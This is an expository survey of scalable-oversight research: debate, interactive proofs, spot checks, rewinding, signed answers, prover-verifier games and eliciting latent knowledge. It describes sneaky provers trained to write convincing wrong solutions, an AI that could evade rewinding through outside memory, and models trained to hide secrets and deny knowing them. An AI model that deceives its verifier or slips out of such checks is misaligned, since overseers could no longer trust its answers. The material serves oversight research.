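The verifier's last step is to calculate P at a point such as (5, 7, 40). Suppose one of the clues is instead "a lawyer finds clause k ambiguous", with k written in binary, so that clause 112 of a 400-clause contract is 001110000. At the end of the protocol, the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about a clause whose binary digits are numbers like 5, 7 and 40, and no such clause exists. If the lawyer made up an answer anyway, it would almost certainly not fit the polynomial that runs through her real answers.

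A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The theorem that debate can decide all of PSPACE relativises, but IP = PSPACE does not. If the oracle's answers are random, then with probability 1 there are problems in PSPACE relative to that oracle that a polynomial-time verifier cannot decide by questioning a single prover.

*How to Avoid Debate* reports that AISI's alignment team considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it still holds when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. This is because people can answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a circuit and turn the circuit into polynomials. The rule of thumb has exceptions, such as when a program can do all the checking, as in Lean. A result that relativises may still not be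 relevant, because a shared oracle can represent the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the AI's intuition.

Insisting on relativisation changes how many provers an overseer needs, and what they must be able to do:

| Problems to cover | Exact definitions only | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers, with cross-examination |
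| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point into a table of unlimited size |

RE contains every problem whose "yes" answers a program can confirm in finite time, however long. It is only of theoretical interest here, since no computer has unlimited memory. The middle column doesn't assume the provers are honest, and it allows them to collude within the stated limits. The right-hand column requires them to compete with each other and play well.

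### What a single prover cannot do

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) shows that no other proof technique solves the single prover's problem in general. ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed. For essentially any time limit t, some procedures that take t steps and consult such an oracle have no single-prover protocol in which the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the protocol allows extra rounds of conversation or requires only computational soundness.

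The proof compares two oracles that differ in a single answer. For example, two lawyers might read the same 400-clause contract. The first would answer "no" to all 80,200 questions about ambiguities and conflicts, while the second would answer "yes" to one of them, so the contract fails by her standards. The verifier has access to the second lawyer. A dishonest prover runs the honest prover's program on the first lawyer's answers, so it sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if the contract were flawless.

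The verifier can tell the two contracts apart only by asking about the one disputed question. If that question could be any of the 80,200, a verifier who asks 100 will hit it about 0.12% of the time. To accept the flawless contract at least two thirds of the time and the faulty one at most a third, it would have to ask more than 26,700. Lying takes the prover hardly any more computation than honesty, so limiting its computing power makes no difference. In a debate, Bob would point to the disputed question.

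Barbara and colleagues proved a second limit, for claims that some hidden piece of data passes a test. The prover's messages must be roughly as long as the hidden data can be, even if the verifier may ask many more questions than the test takes steps.

These theorems are about oracles with no pattern and procedures chosen to be hard. A short check may still be possible if the verdict is less fragile, the oracle has some structure, or the oracle does more than answer questions.

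### Verdicts that survive some wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* requires the procedure to be ε-robust, meaning that its verdict stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the answers it receives are wrong. It argues that people make mistakes anyway, so a verdict that a few mistakes could reverse means little. It suggests making procedures robust by rewording questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

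If the prover's verdict on a robust procedure is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. A verifier who checks m answers at random has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of finding no errors. With ε = 1%, that chance is at most about 13% for 200 checks and less than 1% for 460, even if the procedure involves a billion questions.

Checking without Bob takes more questions. If a two-thirds majority settles every claim in the three-level tree of studies from the debate that limits sensitivity, at least 4,913 of the 970,299 answers must be wrong to reverse the verdict. Catching such a reversal 99% of the time takes about 900 random checks, compared with 293 when Bob uses the structure of the argument to choose where to look.

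Spot checks work only if the prover settles on its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. One version of the protocol uses cryptography for this:

1. The prover writes down every question and answer, and sends a short fingerprint of the list. The fingerprint is built so that the prover can later reveal any entry and show that it was on the list.
2. Using a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, the prover shows that it knows a list with this fingerprint from which the agreed procedure reaches the claimed verdict.
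3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to people. A single wrong answer is enough for rejection.

A dishonest prover gets through at most half the time, so seven runs bring its chance below 1%. The fingerprint makes soundness computational.

Another version achieves statistical soundness by replacing the fingerprint with an interactive proof that rejects any list far from an acceptable one. This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, as in a review that asks about a study's results only if its method is sound. The prover could then wait for the verifier's requests before choosing between several nearly correct lists. To prevent this, the prover must first send a checksum for each level of questions, long enough that no two lists close to the true one share a checksum. The number of spot checks grows with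 the number of levels. The verifier's computing time grows with ε times the total number of questions, so for a fixed ε this version saves much human time but little computer time.

The verifier also has to take robustness on trust, because it depends on the true answers. Suppose a contract passes if fewer than 1% of the 80,200 answers reveal a problem, or at most 801. If the true number is 805, the prover needs to hide only four, and random checks will almost never find them. An overseer can leave a margin by demanding proof that the share is below 0.5% and concluding only that it is below 1%. In the debate that limits sensitivity, Bob can do better, because he checks the margin in the answers Alice reports.

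The same paper has a protocol for fragile procedures, but it needs an unusual oracle, one that is a polynomial of low degree and can answer at points such as (5, 7, 40). The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all its questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u, learns G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle once to check that its answer to G(u) equals F(u). If F is wrong anywhere, it almost certainly differs from the correct answer at u. Soundness is again computational.

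Any database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind, but calculating the extension at a new point generally requires reading the whole database, and the verifier has to trust whoever does the calculation. The protocol does not work with human judgement, because the lawyer cannot say anything about a clause with a 5 in its binary number. *How to Avoid Debate* presents the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

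### Rewinding the AI

An AI model is software, so an overseer who controls the computer can save its state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* uses this ability instead of the fingerprint. Once the prover has worked out its whole list, the verifier saves the prover's state. To see an entry, the verifier restores that state and asks for that entry alone. The prover doesn't remember the other requests, so its answers amount to one fixed list, as the answers of Alice's copies do under cross-examination.

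The verifier must also check that the verdict follows from the human answers. A false calculation may contain only one wrong step, so the prover has to write the whole calculation in an error-correcting code, where changing one step changes a large share of the text. The verifier can then test the calculation by reading a few symbols.

A dishonest prover with unlimited computing power succeeds at most a third of the time, and repetition can make that chance as small as the overseer likes. The verifier puts on the order of 1/ε questions to people. It has to read the procedure once in advance, but after that its computing time barely depends on the procedure's length. The honest prover's work grows only in proportion to that length. Rewinding doesn't make fragile verdicts checkable, so the procedure still has to be robust on the question at hand.

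Part of the motivation is distrust of cryptography when AI is very capable. In two preprints from October 2026, still under review when the paper cited them, OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude claim to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any method can solve logic puzzles. A third preprint describes a faster attack on a problem that underlies much of today's encryption, but the attack depends on those results. None of the three describes an attack on the hash functions used for the fingerprints. Still, an overseer worried about systems far more capable than people has good reason to prefer a guarantee that doesn't depend on limits to what those systems can compute.

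The guarantee depends on the verifier rewinding all of the prover's memory. An AI agent that can write to a file, edit a web page or message another copy of itself could record which entries the verifier has already requested and adapt its later answers. A snapshot must also include any random numbers the model uses. An overseer who runs the model in a sealed virtual machine can meet both requirements, but a customer who uses it over the internet has to trust the company that runs it.

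The experiment's oracle is the judge from the 2018 debate experiment, the small network that names a digit from six bright pixels. The procedure shows the network many random sets of six pixels from one image and accepts a digit if more than half of the network's answers name it. The number of sets ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The verifier queried the network a median of about 76 times throughout this range, and 80 times at the largest size. It would accept a false verdict less than once in a trillion runs.

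The number stayed flat because robustness also stayed flat. For the median image, reversing a verdict would have required changing about 30% of the answers, regardless of the number of sets. This was partly a result of the experiment's design, which included only images that had already shown robustness of at least one eighth with 256 sets.

At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the procedure directly, and the prover about 60 times as long. The direct run was unusually fast because the network's answers were already in a table. If each answer took a person two minutes, both sides' computing time would hardly matter. Sampling alone could have settled this majority vote, and the reported runs used honest provers, so the experiment provides good evidence about computing time but little about what a capable, dishonest prover would try.

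A second test compared rewinding with a fingerprint-based proof system of the type blockchains use. On the same task, the rewinding prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. It does no hashing, and it can use a lower security setting because a cheating prover gets one attempt in front of the verifier instead of unlimited attempts in private.

Rejecting a prover for one wrong answer would be too strict with human raters. A prover that predicts people's answers correctly 99% of the time would fail a round of 76 checks about 53% of the time. In the experiment, a false verdict needed about 30% of the answers to be wrong, so a practical version could allow a few mismatches and ask somewhat more questions.

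### Signed answers and secret data

Sometimes the overseer isn't allowed to see the material an AI's answer is based on. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an employer who needs to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights. An AI has reached a conclusion from the employee's medical records, which the employer isn't allowed to see, and checking that conclusion takes a doctor's judgement about the records. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

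Such proofs exist for ordinary computations, but Chiesa and colleagues show that they cannot exist for every procedure that consults an oracle. A table might have a row for each possible drug molecule and a column for each laboratory test, where 0 means that the molecule passes. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test, so its row contains only zeros, and wants to prove this without revealing the molecule, which is a trade secret.

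A dishonest prover can pick any molecule, pretend that it passes every test, and run the honest prover's program on these invented results. It then sends the same messages as it would if the results were real. The verifier can discover the lie only by having that molecule tested, and it must know the molecule to order the test. Any protocol that stops the dishonest prover therefore also reveals the honest prover's molecule, even if the verifier may work much longer than the original procedure takes.

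Adding a second debater does not help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge together are in the same position as the single verifier and must learn the molecule to catch a lie.

Chiesa and colleagues avoid this obstacle by changing what the oracle returns. Whoever answers a question also digitally signs the question and answer together, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The prover collects signed answers to all its questions, then gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds some data and a record of signed answers that together make the procedure accept. This works because checking signatures is an ordinary computation. The verifier asks the oracle only for the public key, and the procedure can be as fragile as the contract check.

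The signer must be trusted to sign only genuine answers and to keep the questions confidential, because they can contain the secret. The signer could be secure hardware for a database or a model, the laboratory for a test, and the doctor for a medical opinion. Soundness is computational, because a prover that could forge signatures could prove anything.

This protocol saves the verifier's time but not the signer's. In the other protocols, the prover can predict what people would say, and people answer only the spot checks. Here the prover needs a real signature for every answer, so a lawyer would again spend about 2,700 hours on the 400-clause contract. People are also less consistent than the theorem's oracle. The signer gives the same answer when a question is repeated, but a prover could reword the question until a doctor gave a favourable answer.

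### What each protocol has to trust

| Protocol | What the overseer must trust | Questions the verifier asks the oracle | Sound against unlimited provers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks with a fingerprint | The verdict survives a share ε of errors; nobody can forge the fingerprint | 2/ε per run | No |
| Spot checks with checksums | The verdict survives a share ε of errors | About 1/ε for each level of questions | Yes |
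| Low-degree oracle | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial; the cryptography holds | 1 | No |
| Rewinding | The verdict survives a share ε of errors; the AI has no outside memory | About 1/ε | Yes |
| Signed answers | The signer is honest and discreet; nobody can forge signatures | None, except for the public key | No |

None of these protocols needs a second AI, so they avoid debate's requirement that the honest debater be about as capable as the dishonest one. For overseeing a very capable system with limited human time, rewinding looks the most promising. It has statistical soundness and requires little work from the verifier, and keeping a model's memory sealed is a concrete engineering task. However, a very capable system might find a gap in the seal, and the proof does not establish how well the seal holds. Spot checks with checksums avoid that risk but require much more computation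 from the verifier. Signed answers suit private data and laboratory measurements better than long series of human judgements.

All of them require a written procedure that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. *How to Avoid Debate* lists as an open problem the case where the verifier has no such procedure because nobody knows how to do the task the AI is learning.

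## Training models as provers and verifiers

A verifier might learn from examples how to check an answer, even if nobody can write down a procedure for doing so. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained pairs of neural networks to do this. Training rewards the weaker network, the verifier, for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. It rewards the more powerful network, the prover, whenever the verifier answers "yes", even when the correct answer is "no".

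In one task, an image of 10 × 10 coloured squares contains a blue or red plus sign, and the verifier has to say whether the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, but the prover sees all of it and can send one message. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

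### Who commits first

We can expect training to end in honest proofs only if they are an equilibrium of the game, which depends on who commits to a strategy first. For example, suppose half of the images contain a blue plus, and the verifier can't tell which without help. The verifier's penalty is −ln of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's is −ln of the probability the verifier gives to "yes".

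If the prover commits first, it does worse by being honest. When it sends honest coordinates, the verifier learns to rely on them and might give "yes" a probability of 99% when there is a blue plus and 1% when there isn't. The prover's penalty is then 0.01 on half the images and 4.6 on the other half, or 2.3 on average. If it sends the same message for every image, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 50% each time, and the prover's penalty is only 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

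Now suppose the verifier moves first and commits to answering "yes" only if it finds a blue plus at the coordinates it receives. The prover gains nothing by withholding the coordinates, because the verifier will not change its rule. The prover does best by pointing to the blue plus whenever there is one.

If both commit at the same time, honest proofs are an equilibrium, but so is a game in which the prover sends nonsense and the verifier ignores it. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Paradise (2026) tabulates the results in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT:

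| Who commits first | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | No | No |
| Both at once | Yes | No |
| Verifier | Yes | Yes |

The results in the two favourable rows assume that the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the question. Otherwise its best strategy is to give the right answer, which teaches it nothing about checking. The theorems also assume that the verifier can implement some complete and sound rule.

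Working out how the prover would respond to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn and tested the verifier afterwards. High accuracy during training would have been weak evidence that the verifier was hard to fool, because it might have learned to recognise some quirk in the prover's messages that accompanied false claims. They therefore froze the verifier and went on training the prover against it, and also searched directly for messages that it would accept. The verifier rejected all the false claims from the retrained prover and about 99% of those supported by messages found by the search. Another verifier, which had trained with a fully cooperative prover, accepted every false claim. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier may still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

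### Solutions that a small model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. They had noticed that a model trained only to answer school mathematics problems correctly wrote solutions that were hard to follow. It solved each problem in several ways, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

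The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier had used only about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. The same prover network played two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that did so. Each round had two stages:

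1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained in both roles against that verifier.

Both networks started each round from their original state, so only the verifier's collection of examples changed from one round to the next.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out that Shawna is 9 but wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made the father 75. A verifier that had learned to spot bad arithmetic would miss this mistake.

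The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correct answers, and people could judge its solutions as well as those of the original model. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot as training went on, but this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the finding holds, training against only a small verifier also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people.

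To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack of up to 8,000 training steps. The new provers could still fool verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until round 4.

The method did not work for every capability gap. Results were similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but again hard to check, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these failures, but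 they suspect that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the solutions, while a prover similar to its verifier can predict the verifier's mistakes.

The reward also had to discourage differences in style that revealed which role the prover was playing. One version gave a fixed penalty for any solution that did not match the assigned role, however convincing it was, and training went worse. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning what makes a solution correct.

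### Separating the answer from its explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model find the answer and another explain it. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver for accuracy alone. A translator then rewrites the solver's work so that a smaller verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers.

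On school mathematics problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%. A prover trained in roughly the way Kirchner and colleagues had used got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover also could not reason privately before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the two jobs. The translator preserved accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found its translations easier to check, so the legibility tax may remain for human readers.

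A translator that keeps the solver's wrong answers could also make them more persuasive. Kim and Lee reduce this risk by penalising the faithful translator during training if it writes an unusually convincing proof when the solver's answer is wrong. This requires knowing the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues also needed known answers, because their verifier learned from solutions already marked correct or incorrect.

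### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all of these games, the verifier reads a single message and decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier ask questions, and they compare several protocols within one framework. The last column gives the class of problems that each covers in theory:

| Protocol | Provers | Form of the exchange | Problems covered |
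|---|---|---|---|
| Prover–verifier game of Anil and colleagues | 1 | One message, then a verdict | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | 2, competing | One exchange, then a verdict | MA |
| Debate | 2, competing | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Many rounds of questions | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2, unable to communicate | Many rounds of questions | NEXP |

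They also designed zero-knowledge versions of the last two protocols, which could help to stop people from copying a model by questioning it.

Hammond and Adam-Day found that equilibria in the 2021 game match sound proofs only when the players' strategies are restricted, for example by requiring that the prover never act at random. Without such restrictions, a verifier-first equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium.

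Their own game uses worst-case errors instead of average errors. Let E₁ be the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and E₀ its highest probability of error on any false claim. The verifier minimises E₁ + E₀. The prover minimises E₁ − E₀, which rewards it for getting the verifier to accept true and false claims alike. If the problem has a valid interactive proof, the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits to its strategy first.

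Reaching such an equilibrium by training is much harder than defining it. A verifier that is wrong about one question in a million has a very low average error, but its worst-case error can be 100%, and a test set of a few thousand questions will probably miss the failure. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that training on average error is enough for problems that are regular in certain ways. Adding an adversary that searches for the questions on which the verifier does worst can also work, provided that the adversary can produce any possible question.

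The first test of the protocols used pairs of small networks of about ten points each. The verifier had to decide whether the two networks were the same apart from the labels on their points. It could pick a point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. With one prover and many rounds, the verifier learned to answer almost perfectly. The 2021 protocol did not help because it does not let the verifier ask questions. Debate and the protocol with two provers did not help either, because the verifier found it harder to learn to use two provers. So a protocol that covers more problems in theory can be less useful in training.

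The second task was to decide whether a short Python program did what its description required. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. With either form of neural interactive proof, the verifier was around 11% more accurate than one trained alone. The other protocols helped less.

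Hammond and Adam-Day also ran the verifier ten times on each program and counted the programs it got wrong every time. The version with two provers had the fewest. But training used only conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict, which reinforced its habit in debate of rejecting too many programs. When they replaced some of the verdicts with correct ones during training, every protocol did better on this measure, and debate did particularly well. These results are therefore poor evidence for preferring one protocol to another. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

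### Models that prove their answers to a fixed program

Prover–verifier games have mainly been used to train models, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes checking every answer when somebody uses the model. Only the prover is trained, and the verifier is an ordinary program that a person has written and proved statistically sound, so it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s for any question and any prover.

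Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if it usually convinces this verifier. Its verifiability β is the probability, over questions drawn from a given distribution, that it gives an answer and a proof that the verifier accepts. At least a fraction β − s of its answers must then be correct. Because verifiability is an average, a user whose question is unlike anything in the training data may get no acceptable proof. The user is still protected against a wrong answer, because soundness holds for every question.

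The experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, it is 6. The model has to give the answer and two whole numbers a and b that satisfy 84a + 30b = 6, such as −1 and 3. A program can check that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides 84a + 30b, which equals 6, so none can be larger than 6. If the model claimed 3, it could not find a and b to complete the proof, because 84a + 30b is always a multiple of 6. If it claimed 12, the program would find that 12 does not divide 30.

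Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

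After training on accepted proofs alone, the model was right about nearly all the pairs but could prove only about three fifths of its answers. Per 1,000 pairs, the verifier would reject about 385 correct answers along with the 12 wrong ones. When training also included intermediate steps, it would reject about 26 correct answers and 14 wrong ones. Better training makes the system more useful, but the verifier accepts no wrong answers in either case.

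The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding a greatest common divisor. Models that had seen only the first few steps also proved answers for some pairs that needed more, so they had learned more than to copy the steps they were shown. Training with rewards for accepted proofs requires no examples, but it improved the model slowly, and it works only if the model already produces an acceptable proof occasionally. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now widely used to train language models, as an implementation of this method.

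For harder problems, example proofs may be difficult to obtain. Sometimes a developer can work backwards, for example by multiplying two large primes to produce a number whose factors they already know. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns in how the examples were generated instead of a general method. The model would then fail to produce proofs for other questions, but a sound verifier would still not accept wrong answers.

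### Fixed and learned verifiers

A frozen neural network is as fixed as the program that checks greatest common divisors, but it lacks the program's proof of soundness, which covers every message a prover could send. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used frozen language models as verifiers and did not claim formal soundness. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the answers the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected, because it lacked the knowledge to judge them.

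Developers can judge a learned verifier only by the provers they have tried against it. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only for provers of the same type as the helpful one, and they describe their attacks as "far from complete". An attack that fails within 8,000 training steps may succeed within 80,000, or immediately if a more capable prover attempts it. When the capability gap is large, the overseer may have no trusted way to produce a prover as capable as the system under review, and therefore no way to run the most relevant test. The overseer doesn't need that test if the verifier is fixed and statistically sound.

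A fixed verifier requires somebody to define a correct answer and write a sound check for it. Nobody can do this for a question such as whether a contract clause is ambiguous, but a network could learn from clauses that lawyers have already judged and might then judge new ones well. For tasks where even experts can't supply the right answers, Kirchner and colleagues suggest that legibility learned on problems with known answers might carry over, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this.

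## Gaps in computation, knowledge and intuition

An overseer may be unable to judge an answer because the calculation behind it is too long, because a fact is missing, or because the answer comes from a skill that nobody can put into steps. The theorems about proofs and debates mainly deal with long calculations.

Working out who can force a win in the logic game with 100 variables is a problem of computation. The overseer has all the information and understands the rules, so with enough time they could find the answer alone. IP = PSPACE and the debate theorems apply to such questions, and Lean can check any mathematical claim for which the prover can write out a proof.

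The discovery of Neptune illustrates a gap in knowledge. As Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, astronomers inferred the planet's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it is too faint to see with the naked eye. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. More calculation could not have replaced his observation. Similarly, an overseer can't replace with reasoning what an AI has learned from a sensor the overseer lacks or a report the overseer hasn't seen. The debate theorems allow for outside facts only by letting the judge look them up through an oracle, so they give no guarantee when the judge can't consult the source.

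Friedl and colleagues illustrate a gap in intuition with a drone that steers by a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A person receives the same data but can't interpret the clouds of points the LiDAR produces, while the AI may judge the shape and distance of objects well. More data or a faster computer wouldn't help the person much. The theorems apply here only if the AI's judgement can be broken into steps that people can assess.

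Future systems will probably surpass their overseers in computation, knowledge and intuition all at once. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore recommends that oversight experiments combine several kinds of advantage, instead of only hiding a text from the judge.

### A second oracle for machine intuition

An oracle is a reasonable model of human intuition because it gives answers without reasons. A neural network's hunches also come without reasons, so *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a second oracle to model them. Both oracles can now answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". The machine oracle agrees with the human oracle whenever the human oracle answers "yes" or "no", and it also answers some questions on which the human oracle returns "don't know". The debaters can use both oracles, but the judge can use only the human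 one.

Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that some program can compute any of the machine oracle's answers by querying only the human oracle, and that a known function limits how many steps this takes. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, each resting on one machine hunch, and each hunch expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge. Alice can write out all million steps, so the theorem for fully written-out arguments applies. Machine intuition is therefore provably no obstacle if the expansion is short enough to write out.

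Alice could avoid writing a million steps by stating only her 1,000 hunches. Bob picks one, she expands it into 1,000 smaller steps, and he picks one of those for the judge. This takes 2,000 steps in all. It works if the machine oracle has an answer to every question in Alice's argument, because Bob can then look up which hunch is wrong. But if the oracle returns "don't know" to all 1,000 questions, Alice can answer "no" to each and be wrong only once. Bob then has to expand every answer to find the error, which takes a million steps. The obfuscated argument problem therefore returns when the AI has no intuition about the answers.

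The model's assumptions favor debate, since both debaters share one machine oracle whose answers are never wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving also acknowledge that debate cannot check the machine oracle if it is too far ahead of the human one.

### Knowledge drawn from data

Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data. Debate is designed to check reasoning. But experts may trust a concept because they have seen it work for years, and they can't pass that experience on to a layperson in a debate.

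A model learns a skill such as translation from millions of sentences, so a debate might need a branch the size of the whole training set wherever the model relied on that skill. Even so, a reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that a lie about a translation would probably soon lead to a contradiction. If Alice invents a meaning for a word, Bob can ask copies of her to translate other sentences that contain it. This defence is good for subjects with many connected facts but weaker for an isolated hunch.

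Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, considers a model that predicts what a person will say next. The model may represent the person's thoughts in detail but be unable to answer questions about them. Information is inaccessible in this sense if people can't check it and a model trained on what they can check doesn't provide it as a by-product. For example, people can easily check a bank statement, but may be unable to check whether the money is really there. They can wait to see whether a machine breaks tomorrow, but may have no way to see the damage inside it today.

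Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a society that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, and trains a model to predict how the planets move across the sky. Anyone can compare the predictions with the sky, but correct predictions don't reveal the law of gravity, even if the network relies on something equivalent.

Christiano compares an overseer who uses only accessible information to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. The company would use up whatever it couldn't measure, such as customers' goodwill and code quality. Mostly for this reason, he doubted that amplification or debate could be enough on its own.

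### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI to report what it knows regardless of how training has shaped it internally. In the talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and speeds of objects to predict the next frame. He argues that eliciting such knowledge would solve much of the problem of deploying powerful AI safely, even if it worked only where there is little doubt about what the model knows.

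Friedl and colleagues show why the obvious method, training a model on questions people can answer and hoping it stays honest on the rest, can fail. Suppose an engineer correctly labels 10,000 pieces of code as sound or faulty. A model that reports its own beliefs about the code gets full marks, and so does a model that predicts what the engineer would say. When later code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first model reports it, but the second, called an evaluation simulator, approves the code.

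Formally, an answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes) for every alternative y′,

where P is the AI's own probability. Honesty therefore allows mistakes, as long as the AI reports its best guess. The main theorem concerns training methods that have no preference among systems that do equally well in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, the result is worse. Every system that earns the highest reward is then a simulator, because an honest one loses marks whenever the evaluator is wrong.

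The theorem doesn't establish how often perfect feedback would lead to a simulator, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites studies in which signals in a model's hidden layers predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading, which is some evidence that such methods could find useful information.

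*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model, for instance, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secrets was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. The researchers could tell when an auditor had found a secret because they had planted it, but nobody could check an auditor's answer this way if only the AI knew the fact.

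### Imitative generalisation

Christiano's "learning the prior", also called imitative generalisation, is an attempt to give people the knowledge instead of asking the model for answers. Suppose a set of labelled photographs shows huskies only on snow, and the task is to label new photographs in which some huskies stand on grass. A network might learn that a white lower half means "husky". People would find that rule absurd, even if they had never heard of huskies.

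The method searches for a written guide z that people find plausible and that helps them label the known photographs correctly:

choose z to maximise log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the guide, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that people who use it give to the correct label y for photograph x. In practice, models trained to imitate people would supply both numbers. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a white lower half" may fit the known photographs equally well. If people consider the first description 1,000 times as plausible, its score is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9, and it wins. People then use the guide to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

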